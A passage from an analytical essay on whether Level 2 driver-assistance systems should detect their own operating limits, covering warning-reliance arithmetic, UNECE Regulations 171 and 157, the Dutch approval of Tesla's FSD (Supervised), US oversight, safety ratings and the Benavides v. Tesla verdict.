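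However, a system can often recognise a situation it cannot handle. A car can determine from a map that it is in a town, even if it cannot drive there. It can determine from its speed that its cruise control will not respond to stopped vehicles, even if it cannot identify one. The premise that recognising takes the same ability as handling is close to true only when the software confidently misreads a situation, because its internal signals then look the same as when it is right.

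A map check would have kept Autopilot off the roads where two drivers died when their cars went under crossing lorries. The crash record therefore does not support the claim, which a sceptic might make, that software can recognise only trivial limits.

Systems can also come to handle situations that they once could not. The NTSB notes that a new federal braking standard covers the conditions of both Ford crashes, and that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, now tests adaptive cruise control against a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h. A car that does well in such a test brakes for the vehicle, so the driver no longer needs a warning about that limit. A maker might reasonably prefer to spend its engineers' time on removing limits instead of detecting them. But this removes only one limit at a time, and drivers still encounter the others in the meantime.

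### Waiting for the warning

The most serious objection is that limit detection could work quite well and still make driving more dangerous. Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher, describes the general pattern in University of York's *Driver assist*: when an advisory system works well for long enough, people stop treating it as advisory and start to rely on it. Applied to warnings, the argument is:

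1. Drivers who have nearly always received a warning take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.
2. The software will sometimes be silent in an unhandled scenario.
3. A driver who is relying on the warnings will then do worse than one who never had any.
4. Therefore, limit detection leads drivers to behave as if they were at Level 3, in a car without a Level 3 system's duty to issue a request to intervene.

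Tesla seems to have a similar worry about its driver monitoring. The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* tells owners that the absence of a warning does not make it safe to stop paying attention, presumably because some would otherwise think it did.

One reply is that drivers without warnings become complacent too, because after months of faultless steering they learn that nothing happens when they look away. A warning might at least replace that misplaced trust with trust in something designed to detect trouble. This is plausible for drivers who have already stopped watching, since they have little attention left to lose, but less persuasive for those who still watch fairly well and might stop if they came to rely on warnings.

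In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman supports notifying drivers when a feature meets a limit, but the essay also gives a reason to worry about such notifications. Koopman writes that a car that stops automatically at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the less capable car knows who is responsible for stopping. The same reasoning seems to apply to a car that announces most of its limits.

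Even if all this is right, warnings would not necessarily cause more crashes overall. They help in the situations the software warns about and do harm in the others, so the net effect depends on how many there are of each.

### The break-even point

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a driver without warnings misses 5% of unhandled scenarios. With warnings, the same driver misses only 1% of the scenarios that the software announces, but 15% of those it does not. If the software announces a share a of all unhandled scenarios, the driver misses this share overall:

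0.01a + 0.15(1 − a) = 0.15 − 0.14a

Warnings reduce the total only if:

0.15 − 0.14a < 0.05

0.14a > 0.10

a > 0.714

The software therefore has to announce more than about 71% of unhandled scenarios before the driver is better off with it.

| Share of scenarios announced | Share the driver misses |
|---|---|
| No warning system | 5.0% |
| 50% | 8.0% |
| 71.4% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 1.1% |

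On these numbers, a detector that catches half of all unhandled scenarios raises the driver's misses by 60%. The simulator detector that Liang and colleagues built would be below the break-even point on one of their three driving models and almost exactly at it on the other two. A driver with a second and a half of warning would probably miss far more than the assumed 1% of announced failures. If the driver missed 4%, the break-even point would rise to 91%.

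The result is very sensitive to how much drivers come to rely on the warnings. If m₀ is the share missed without a warning system, m₁ the share missed when the software gives a warning, and m₂ the share missed when it stays silent, the break-even point is:

a = (m₂ − m₀) / (m₂ − m₁)

With m₀ at 5% and m₁ at 1%, it varies like this:

| Share missed when the software is silent (m₂) | Share it must announce |
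|---|---|
| 5% (no added reliance) | Any |
| 6% | 20% |
| 8% | 43% |
| 15% | 71% |
| 30% | 86% |

Nobody has measured m₂ in drivers who have had weeks of reliable warnings, so the reliance argument could be decisive or almost irrelevant.

It is also unrealistic to keep m₂ at 15% however poor the detector is, since few drivers would wait for an alarm that announces one scenario in ten. If reliance instead grows in proportion to detection, so that m₂ rises from 5% for a useless detector to 15% for a perfect one, the driver's misses peak at 5.9% when the software announces 30% of scenarios and return to 5% when it announces 60%. A very poor detector does little harm because drivers don't trust it, but a somewhat better one can do more harm if drivers trust it while it still misses many scenarios.

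Partial detection looks better if it is complete for one kind of limit. In a hypothetical feature, 40% of unhandled scenarios are roads outside its operational design domain (ODD). The software uses a map check to alert drivers to all of these, but gives no alert for the other 60%. If drivers start to wait for an alert in every kind of trouble, they miss 9.4% of scenarios. If they rely on alerts only for unsuitable roads and otherwise watch as before, they miss 3.4%. A maker would therefore do better to give a specific alert, such as "unsuitable road", than a general one that drivers might expect to cover every limit.

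### Too many alarms

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which are the basis of another objection:

1. Unhandled scenarios are rare.
2. A detector for trouble in general will therefore give mostly false alarms.
3. Drivers ignore an alarm that is usually false, or the maker makes it less noticeable.
4. Therefore, a requirement would annoy drivers without making them much safer.

People do not always ignore imperfect alarms, although the arithmetic behind the false alarms is sound. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, an experiment with cockpit alerts, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. It concluded that there is a case for accepting more false alarms, because systems that tend to miss things appear to harm performance.

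A driver might face a far higher ratio of false alarms to misses than the four to one in the experiment. If the system could not handle one minute in 1,000, the example detector would produce about a hundred false alarms for every miss. The experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to that ratio.

Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people an aid for telling signals from non-signals. Aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved their performance, but one that was 60% reliable did not. High reliability in an experiment with frequent signals doesn't show that an alarm for rare events would be credible. The illustrative detector would be right in 99% of minutes, yet about 92% of its alerts would be false, because nearly all its correct results would come from minutes with no event and no alert.

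The objection about nuisance alarms is much weaker against specific checks, such as those for a blocked lens or the end of a motorway, because they rarely give false alarms. It is therefore a good reason not to require a general alarm for every kind of trouble, but a poor reason to leave out a map check for the end of a motorway.

### What the makers admit

Supporters of limit detection usually start with the driver:

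1. Many people cannot supervise a dependable feature for long.
2. Makers know this.
3. A maker that can foresee a danger should reduce it if it reasonably can.
4. Limit detection would reduce this danger.
5. Therefore, makers should provide it.

Carmakers have publicly acknowledged, in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 2 Driver Monitoring Principles*, that some customers' confusion about their role has led to complacency, misuse or abuse, and sometimes to a crash. The Alliance presented the principles in *Auto Innovators Announces Driver Monitoring Safety Principles* (2021) on behalf of carmakers that account for nearly 99% of new vehicles sold in the United States.

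In a survey cited by the NTSB, the share of owners comfortable with treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three makers' systems. Human nature alone would not produce such a range, so design and marketing probably also matter. In a separate study on real roads, drivers using a hands-on system received a first warning for letting go of the wheel every 3.2 miles on average.

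Carmakers can't easily claim that inattention is unexpected when some of their marketing shows inattentive drivers. Fortune (2026) reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to her children in the back.

Koopman told Congress that automated steering is a convenience feature, not a safety feature (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). If the feature exists mainly for convenience, any extra risk to people outside the car is harder to justify. Koopman also urged lawmakers not to let human drivers take the blame for crashes that start with a technology fault.

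The argument's weak premise is that limit detection would reduce the danger. The carmakers accept that drivers supervise poorly but conclude that cars need driver monitoring. Under the Alliance for Automotive Innovation principles, monitoring should be standard, and drivers should not be able to switch it off while the Level 2 feature is on. The principles recommend telling customers about a feature's limits, but they do not recommend that the car recognise when it has reached one.

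Monitoring can fail too, as it did in both Ford crashes, and Tesla warns Dutch owners that its system may not alert an inattentive driver. This doesn't show that limit detection would do better, but the two may fail at different times, which is a more convincing reason to have both. Suppose monitoring misses 20% of inattentive drivers and limit detection misses 50% of unhandled scenarios. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail in only 10% of cases where an inattentive driver meets an unhandled scenario. These figures are again only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out any effect of the warnings on how closely people watch.

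### Fading paint and thickening fog

A supporter can also argue from what the driver is in a position to know:

1. Somebody has to notice when a feature reaches a limit.
2. The maker set or measured many of these limits, and the driver often cannot judge them from the driver's seat.
3. The maker can build a check for them into the car.
4. Therefore, the car should recognise those limits.

Koopman asks how faded a lane line can be before a camera can no longer detect it, and how a driver is supposed to know when that has happened unless the car signals it. Similarly, a driver in a mountain pass cannot tell exactly when haze has become the "fog" mentioned in the manual.

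The essay distinguishes limitations from misbehaviours. A limitation is a predictable boundary that the driver understands and can deal with comfortably, such as a feature that never attempts to detect traffic lights. An ordinary driver would struggle with a feature that handles vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones. A warning that it "might not detect all traffic lights" is no better, because it gives the driver nothing specific to look for. Koopman wants the car to enforce any limit that is a matter of degree. He would count sudden swerves and other misbehaviours that no ordinary person could correct in time as design defects.

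If a Level 2 system does not have to recognise its limits, drivers must do so themselves. Tesla makes owners responsible for learning the limitations of Full Self-Driving, although the list in its manual is incomplete. The first example on the list is interaction with pedestrians, cyclists and other road users, which is part of most driving in a town.

The argument holds only for limits that makers know about, and Tesla's warning about unexplained swerves confirms that they don't know them all. It is harder to answer the NTSB's finding that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in the Ford crashes or in its earlier Level 2 investigations. The finding is odd in one respect, because Ford's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off for stationary vehicles. But both drivers were distracted, and knowing the system better would not have made either of them see the car ahead.

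This suggests that the argument depends more on when drivers need the information than on what they already know. Unlike a manual, an alert can reach a distracted driver at the moment it matters. It can also reach someone who has rented or borrowed the car and never received instruction from a dealer.

### The thousandth stop sign

Koopman imagines a feature whose maker advertises that it stops at stop signs. If it stopped at only half of them, drivers would be ready to brake at every one. If it had stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone would be ready when it drove through the thousandth. As an argument for limit detection:

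1. Drivers learn what to watch for from how the feature behaves.
2. As the feature improves, each kind of failure becomes rarer and drivers stop expecting it.
3. When an unexpected failure does happen, drivers react late or not at all.
4. Therefore, the better a Level 2+ feature drives, the less its maker can depend on the driver, and the more the car has to notice for itself.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. The NTSB cites research in which newer systems that steered for longer without interruption led drivers to do considerably more secondary activities, such as using a phone, than older systems from the same maker did. TechSpot also describes how capable software can change an owner's driving habits well before the car is autonomous. It quotes Scott Moura, who directs a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, asking of vehicle automation,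 "is it for safety, or is it for convenience?"

How much this matters depends on two rates. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* treats a test car and its supervisor as one system, in which failures that get past both depend on the software's failure rate multiplied by the supervisor's. Some invented figures for stop signs show what can happen:

| Signs the software would run | How often the driver then fails to brake | Signs run per million |
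|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 10 | 9 |

In this example, the software becomes 500 times better at stopping, yet the car runs ten times as many signs. A further large improvement then more than makes up for the drivers' failures to brake. If drivers in the middle row failed to brake only once in 100 times, the car would run 10 signs per million, fewer than before. So better automation can make a car less safe, though it doesn't have to, and the maker cannot find out whether it does by testing the software alone.

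Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who run Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance technology, are more optimistic. In *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), they argue that interventions should be rare for supervision to be effective, and that proper driver monitoring can keep the person vigilant between them. They also think that people mostly fail through distraction, often in good weather on ordinary roads, whereas software mostly fails in bad weather, on difficult roads or in complicated traffic.

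If they are right, multiplying the two rates overstates the danger, because a driver is likely to be paying attention in the conditions the software cannot handle. Most drivers probably do pay more attention in heavy rain, but the NTSB ruled out weather as a factor in both Ford crashes. In San Antonio, the software could not handle a stopped car on a lit motorway, an ordinary road on which a driver might well look at a screen. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also compare the driver to a pilot supervising an autopilot, but Hawkins, writing for the University of York, points out that pilots have far more training than the average driver.

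The stop-sign argument for warnings also supports the objection that drivers will come to rely on them. If a driver learns from 999 successful stops not to watch for stop signs, then a driver who gets 999 timely warnings should learn to wait for the next one. A supporter of warnings cannot consistently accept this reasoning in the first case and reject it in the second. One solution is to have the car act on its limits instead of only warning the driver about them.

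### Enforcing what the car can easily know

Several people and organisations hold positions between requiring full limit detection and requiring none. Koopman wants every Level 2 feature to enforce its ODD by not switching on outside it and by switching off gracefully when the car leaves it. A driver under effective monitoring would deal with the rest. This goes further than the 2021 article *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, which said a safe Level 2 car needed only the addition of effective driver monitoring. The NTSB also supports enforcement, at least of limits on which roads a feature can be used, because enforcement does not rely on drivers following instructions.

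The feasibility and nuisance arguments have little force against this position, because a map check is possible and accurate. Relying on it does little harm as long as drivers don't expect the car to detect every other situation it can't handle. Fog and faded lane markings are harder to check for, because the software has to estimate them and will sometimes be wrong.

An enforcement rule would also have a loophole, because the maker writes the ODD and can reduce what the car has to enforce by setting wider limits. If a company declared its feature suitable for all roads and all weather, the car would have nothing to check. The rule would therefore work only if somebody also made sure that the declared ODD matched what the feature could do in tests.

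### Restricting the feature

A maker can also limit the feature so that the driver has less to correct when the software makes a mistake. comma.ai does this by capping openpilot's steering. According to *Safety*, the car needs 0.9 seconds at the maximum permitted steering to move one metre sideways, which is roughly the space on either side of a car in a motorway lane. The cap works whether or not the software has recognised its mistake, but the driver must still react quickly. The slowest of the attentive drivers in the Phoenix experiment took 1.4 seconds to react to a sudden drift, by which time the car might already have been over the line.

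The NTSB would restrict speed, because BlueCruise's hands-on mode operates at speeds well above those at which its emergency braking is likely to work. It also suggests that a car could allow less speeding in roadworks. Koopman's comparison of traffic lights leads to a blunter restriction, which is to leave out an ability until it works nearly every time.

With restrictions, drivers have no alert to wait for and no false alarms to ignore, but they can use the feature in fewer situations. A commuter whose car does not assist above 65 mph may drive at 70 without assistance, and whether that is safer depends on how well the commuter drives.

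### Making the driver the main safeguard

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Mobileye put driver monitoring first. Its large advantage over limit detection is that a camera pointed at the driver does not need to interpret the road. It can therefore help with all six kinds of unhandled scenario, including those where the system misreads the scene with high confidence.

Better rules would make driver monitoring more useful. Under the Euro NCAP criteria that the NTSB describes, a system has to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that met those criteria should have given a warning. Monitoring would still not help drivers who are looking straight at an obstacle and expect the car to brake.

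Koopman wants monitoring to develop into attention management, in which the car helps the driver stay alert and drives more cautiously when that fails. The NTSB favours designs that keep the driver involved from the start. In one such design, the driver and the software share the steering. The car holds its lane less precisely and the driver can feel this, which research suggests keeps drivers more engaged. This design only works with hands on the wheel, and a manufacturer may not want to advertise less precise steering.

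A system that detects its limits could also tighten driver monitoring without announcing the limit. The NTSB noted that BlueCruise did not require more attention in the Philadelphia roadworks than on an open motorway. A car that recognised roadworks, glare or an unusual scene could shorten the time it lets the driver look away, much as Tesla's 2023 recall increased the checks near traffic lights. A false alarm would then make the driver watch the road for a few extra seconds, so the maker could set a low threshold for detection. Drivers might eventually learn that lenient monitoring means an easy road, and pay less attention. Monitoring would also not tighten when the software mistakes a stopped lorry for an overhead sign, because it would not have detected a problem.

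## What vehicle regulations and courts require

In much of the world, a carmaker that wants to sell a Level 2 feature must meet *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, 61 parties apply it. The regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which UNECE treats as Level 2 under J3016. Although J3016 leaves open whether such a system should recognise its limits, UNECE requires the system to try to detect them and the maker to account for those it can't detect.

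### Declared boundaries and detected ones

UNECE uses the term "system boundaries", which is wider than the operational design domain (ODD). It includes the measurable limits within which the maker designed the feature to help, and any conditions that affect the feature's ability to work as intended. Low sun that affects the feature is therefore still a system boundary, even if the maker declares the feature suitable for every motorway at every hour. This narrows the loophole that a very wide ODD would open in a simple enforcement rule.

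Before approval, the maker has to give the national approval authority four things:

1. a description of the boundaries, and of how the car will notify the driver about them;
2. a list of the boundaries that the system can detect, and how it detects them;
3. for each declared boundary that it cannot detect, a justification of why this does not make the feature unsafe;
4. an account of what the car does if the feature stays on beyond a boundary.

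UNECE's guidance includes road type, lane markings, roadworks, crashes, fog, rain, light and other road users among the factors to consider. Once the car is on the road, the requirements on the system depend on what its software has detected.

| What the software has detected | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| The car is outside a boundary when the driver tries to start the feature | Not become active |
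| The car is approaching a boundary | Inform the driver with "appropriate lead time" |
| The car has crossed a boundary | Go into stand-by, notify the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a controllable way |
| The feature has reached its limit in a bend and a front tyre is starting to cross the line | Keep steering as far as possible, and give a visual warning plus a sound or vibration |
| A failure, such as a blocked or misaligned sensor | End its help safely, gradually if that is safe, and inform the driver |

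Most of these duties begin only after detection, and the duty to detect is weaker, since the system "shall aim to detect" its boundaries. UNECE explains that it uses "shall aim to" for things a system should generally do but may not always manage. It also accepts that a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions, so failing to detect a fog bank is not automatically a breach.

The wording is stricter for failures, which the system "shall be capable of detecting". UNECE counts sensor blockage as a failure, so the stricter duty covers a lens caked in road salt. Low sun is harder to classify, but it leaves the camera intact and the guidance on boundaries mentions light conditions. This suggests that the weaker duty applies, which manufacturers whose cameras are affected by glare would presumably prefer.

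The rule on bends addresses one complaint from the Lake Constance tests, in which lane centring sometimes shut down halfway round a bend. UNECE requires the system to avoid a sudden loss of steering support and to be able to adjust its speed to the curve. But the regulation doesn't cover steering functions already approved under the older UN Regulation 79 unless the maker declares them part of the newer system, so cars without this protection can still be sold.

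UNECE also requires makers to declare the highest speed at which the car can avoid a stationary vehicle on a motorway while braking at no more than 5 m/s², and the highest speed at which it can do so by braking harder. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes about 130 metres, so a maker that declares 130 km/h for that rate is also promising that the car can recognise a stopped vehicle from farther away than that. These declarations should reveal limits like Ford's undisclosed 65 mph cut-off for stationary vehicles. Makers must also give owners free, non-technical information about the system's limitations and boundaries.

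A second declaration covers nine road events, including toll stations, the end of a motorway, long-term roadworks, railway crossings and traffic lights. For each one, the maker states whether it is a boundary, and whether the system can't respond, can respond once it detects the event, or can give an early warning. The maker is allowed to answer that the system can't respond. The authority then checks the declared abilities in track tests, running each basic test at least twice. The maker must also show that the system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests.

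These requirements work best for limits that the maker knows about and the software can detect. For unforeseen objects and scenes that the software misreads with high confidence, UNECE relies on the driver and on data from cars in use. Makers must report each year how often the system switched itself off because of a failure or a crossed boundary. That count omits boundaries the software failed to detect, unless the failure led to a reportable crash, meaning one that caused an injury needing medical help or set off the airbags.

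### How the car must watch the driver

Under the 2024 text, the car monitors both hands and eyes. If the driver looks away at more than 10 km/h, the latest permitted responses are these:

| Seconds since the driver looked away | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 | Request to look at the road |
| 8 | Stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | Alert to take direct control |
| 18 | Start of an automatic stop |

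At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres before the first request and 650 metres before it begins to stop. Under a separate time limit, the car must ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The older European steering rules allowed 15 seconds.

A driver can reset the timer that tracks how long they look away from the road by looking back for a "sufficient duration", which the maker chooses and which may be as short as 0.2 seconds. The BlueCruise driver in San Antonio reset his with glances of 0.4 seconds or less. UNECE requires makers to have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as demanding a longer look at the road, but leaves the details to them. It also acknowledges that monitoring can't directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving.

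### Hands off, on all kinds of road

In the 2024 text, the paragraphs on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres that the car starts by itself were blank and marked "Reserved". UNECE has been filling them in since. GlobalAutoRegs (2024) lists a first series of amendments, dated December 2024 and since adopted, for such manoeuvres and for systems that do not ask the driver to put hands on the wheel. A UNECE working party endorsed a second series in January 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records that it was adopted that June.

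The second series lets a car overtake without the driver's approval. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, drivers may have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on it everywhere else, including in towns.

Representatives at the January meeting had more doubts than the votes suggest. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the minutes, in which China's representative asked whether there was any evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the drafting group answered that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the last one. This explains the timetable but doesn't answer the question about evidence. Norway also worried that hands-free driving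 and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving.

UNECE delegates are still adjusting the boundary clause. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal that would amend it to specify that the system leaves active mode, except when it is stopping the car for an unresponsive driver. The proposal also defines a "highway-like road" as one with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions and no level junctions or crossings, all of which a car can look up on a map. A related proposal would allow hands-free driving on such roads at up to 130 km/h.

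### Tesla's Dutch approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, went further in spring 2026 by approving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also drives in towns and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. BMW and Ford already had hands-free approvals, but only for motorways. RDW emphasises that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

RDW used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a set of slides by two RDW officials, explains why end-to-end models may need an exemption. Such a model sometimes cannot "practically be bound by specific limits", and it may not behave identically when a test is repeated. A regulation that relies on declared boundaries is hard to apply to such a model, because the engineers never wrote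 down the limits of what it learned. Under Article 39, the maker must instead show at least equivalent safety, and RDW describes doing this with statistics, simulation, track tests and a sort of driving examination on public roads.

ETSC objected to both the approval and the approach behind it. Its automation specialist, Mütze, had already explained the reasoning in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (2024). He argues that regulators accept weaker performance from a Level 2 system because a driver supervises it, then add a camera to monitor the driver because people supervise badly. The camera can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. Mütze concludes that it is unfair to leave drivers responsible for a task they did not train for and that people are known to do poorly, when Level 3 systems that take over responsibility are already on sale. He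 wants hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres for comfort prohibited at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe.

In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for proof of a safety benefit beyond what automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping technology already provide, and cited American insurance research that found little evidence of such a benefit. It also asked what RDW had done about the concerns behind NHTSA's investigation of impaired cameras.

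RDW published its fullest public defence of the approval, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, after a debate in the Dutch parliament. It describes more than 3,000 hours of RDW's own testing, over 1,000 test runs, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. The tests included extreme weather and busy city traffic. RDW also required Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead of yearly. ETSC had drawn attention to a Reuters report that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data and did not rely on Tesla's figures alone.

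This is a serious reply to the charge that RDW relied on Tesla's own claims. It is less useful on limit detection, because RDW doesn't explain how the European version recognises that its cameras are impaired, though it had earlier said that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. RDW also changed its description of the system from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in its first explanation to "at least as safe" after the debate.

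RDW adds that nearly 40,000 Teslas have driven about 24 million kilometres with the feature without any relevant incidents. That is encouraging, but the distance is too short to draw much of a conclusion about deaths. If ordinary driving killed five people per billion kilometres, to take an illustrative figure, one would expect about 0.12 deaths over that distance even without the software.

The approval applies only in the Netherlands and in other countries that recognise it, and nearly a dozen have. A vote on extending it to the whole EU is due on 15 December 2026. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), the extension needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, and a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. France had been among the sceptics but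 will now vote in favour. Tesla has tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the feature Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers can now set it to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. The original text of Regulation 171 does not allow a default offset above the speed limit.

ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that a vote to authorise Tesla's exemption would oblige the European Commission to start adapting the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. The exemption could then become a general rule after a discussion held behind closed doors.

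### The firmer rule for Level 3

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 motorway feature. Its central duty is for the system to recognise, not just aim to recognise, all situations in which it needs to hand control back, and then to issue a transition demand, the regulation's name for a request to intervene.

When the car is approaching the end of the motorway, the system must demand that the driver take over early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. If something unexpected happens, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The car keeps driving after the demand and makes the alert more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, though a severe failure can shorten this time. At 130 km/h, a car travels about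 360 metres in ten seconds.

A Level 2 driver gets no such allowance, only "appropriate lead time" before a boundary, and only if the software detects it. Suppose low sun blinds the cameras of two otherwise identical cars, one Level 2 and one Level 3, and neither system notices. The Level 3 system has broken the rule that applies to it, but the Level 2 car's maker may have complied with Regulation 171 by aiming for the system to detect such conditions and persuading the authority that an attentive driver would cope.

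A legal duty to recognise every situation it can't handle doesn't give software the ability to do so. Level 3 software can also misread a lorry with high confidence. But a maker that can't meet the duty has to restrict the feature in advance to conditions where it can, and if the system still misses a situation, the duty determines whose failure that was.

### China's planned standard

China intends to regulate Level 2 separately. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2, which would apply to new models from January 2027. China's delegate told the UNECE working party in January 2026 that the country was still developing the standard and was following Regulation 171 closely.

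The draft would let a system switch on only within the operating conditions its maker designed it for, so the car would have to check at least some of those conditions. The car would also have to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. This resembles the enforcement that Koopman and the NTSB favour. A mandatory standard would have large effects, since China is the biggest car market and Chinese carmakers sell city-street assistance in ordinary family cars. Claims Journal reports that Tesla began sending its own version to some cars in China on 4 December 2026.

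### The United States after the sale

The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2. No rule specifies which limits a feature must detect, how early it must warn the driver, or how closely it must monitor the driver. Manufacturers certify their own cars to the federal standards that do exist, such as those for brakes and airbags, and need no approval before selling them. RDW contrasts this with Europe, where an authority must approve a car before it is sold.

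NHTSA therefore relies on its power over defects, which it can use even if a car hasn't broken any standard. It used this power in the 2023 Autopilot recall. Its current investigation of how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility shows that a defect case can consider whether a system detects its own limits. But NHTSA usually uses this power only after crashes, and the current investigation has already taken more than two years.

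The United States is better than Europe at collecting crash reports in one place. NHTSA's reporting order has the gaps that the NTSB found, but ETSC still considers Europe worse off, because it has no central agency to investigate crashes involving assisted driving and is, in ETSC's words, "driving blind". Under Regulation 171, manufacturers report serious crashes to the authority that approved the car, and that authority may be in a different country from the crash.

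An American manufacturer can leave out limit detection and sell the car immediately, but it risks a recall years later. A European manufacturer must first explain the omission to an authority, which may accept the explanation.

### Ratings as pressure

Safety ratings can push makers where the law doesn't, because buyers and insurers read them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards in March 2024. It looked for several things:

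- monitoring of both the driver's gaze and hands;
- quick, escalating reminders, and a safe procedure if the driver doesn't respond;
- lane changes that the driver starts or confirms;
- steering that the driver can share without switching the feature off;
- a feature that won't work with the seat belt undone or emergency braking switched off.

Of the 14 systems IIHS rated, none was good, Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The criteria concern the driver's engagement, not how well the sensors identify obstacles, so a car could earn a good rating while giving no warning in fog.

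Euro NCAP grades assisted driving on how well the car assists, how well it keeps the driver engaged, and how well it protects people when something goes wrong. It adds the lower of the first two scores to the third. In the first round, in 2020, the Tesla Model 3 got 87 out of 100 for assistance but only 36 for driver engagement. Euro NCAP therefore added 36 to the car's 95 for safety backup and graded it "moderate" with 131 out of 200.

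This is a sensible way to treat capable software that drivers tend to trust too much, because it discourages a maker from improving the steering while neglecting the driver. But a rating can't stop anyone from selling the car, and a buyer who wants hands-free driving may not mind a moderate grade.

### Roles and liability

The driver's role under J3016 doesn't determine who pays for a crash. Even if the driver was looking at a phone, a court may find that the maker sold a defective car, that it failed to warn the driver adequately, or that several people share the fault. Criminal liability is a separate question. Mütze notes that prosecutors charged the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, a charge that does not depend on whether Ford's software should have detected the stopped car.

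The best-known American example is Benavides v. Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

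The families sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. The jurors had to decide whether the car had a design defect, whether Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings, and whether either had been a legal cause of the harm. The road was central to the defect claim, because the families' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and chosen not to prevent drivers from using it elsewhere. The NTSB had made the same complaint about the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. Tesla replied that McGee alone was responsible, since he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator while looking for a phone, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

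On 1 August 2025 the jury found against Tesla on both the design and the warnings. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had settled with the families separately, and 33% to Tesla. Compensatory damages were $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

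The jury could divide fault between McGee and Tesla, so it could accept that he had failed badly at supervising and still hold the company partly responsible for letting him use the feature there. The verdict doesn't show how much the road mattered, because a finding of a design defect doesn't separate the missing map check from weak driver monitoring or from the way Tesla advertised Autopilot. All of these came up at the trial.

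One verdict does not bind other juries, and two in California had cleared Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. Many cases never reach a jury. ETSC reports that Tesla settled with the daughter of a woman who died in 2023 after a Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode struck her. A settlement compensates a family but does not decide whether the car should have recognised the limits of what it could detect.

### The moral crumple zone

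Critics fear that Level 2 systems create what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article on human-robot interaction. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its maker.

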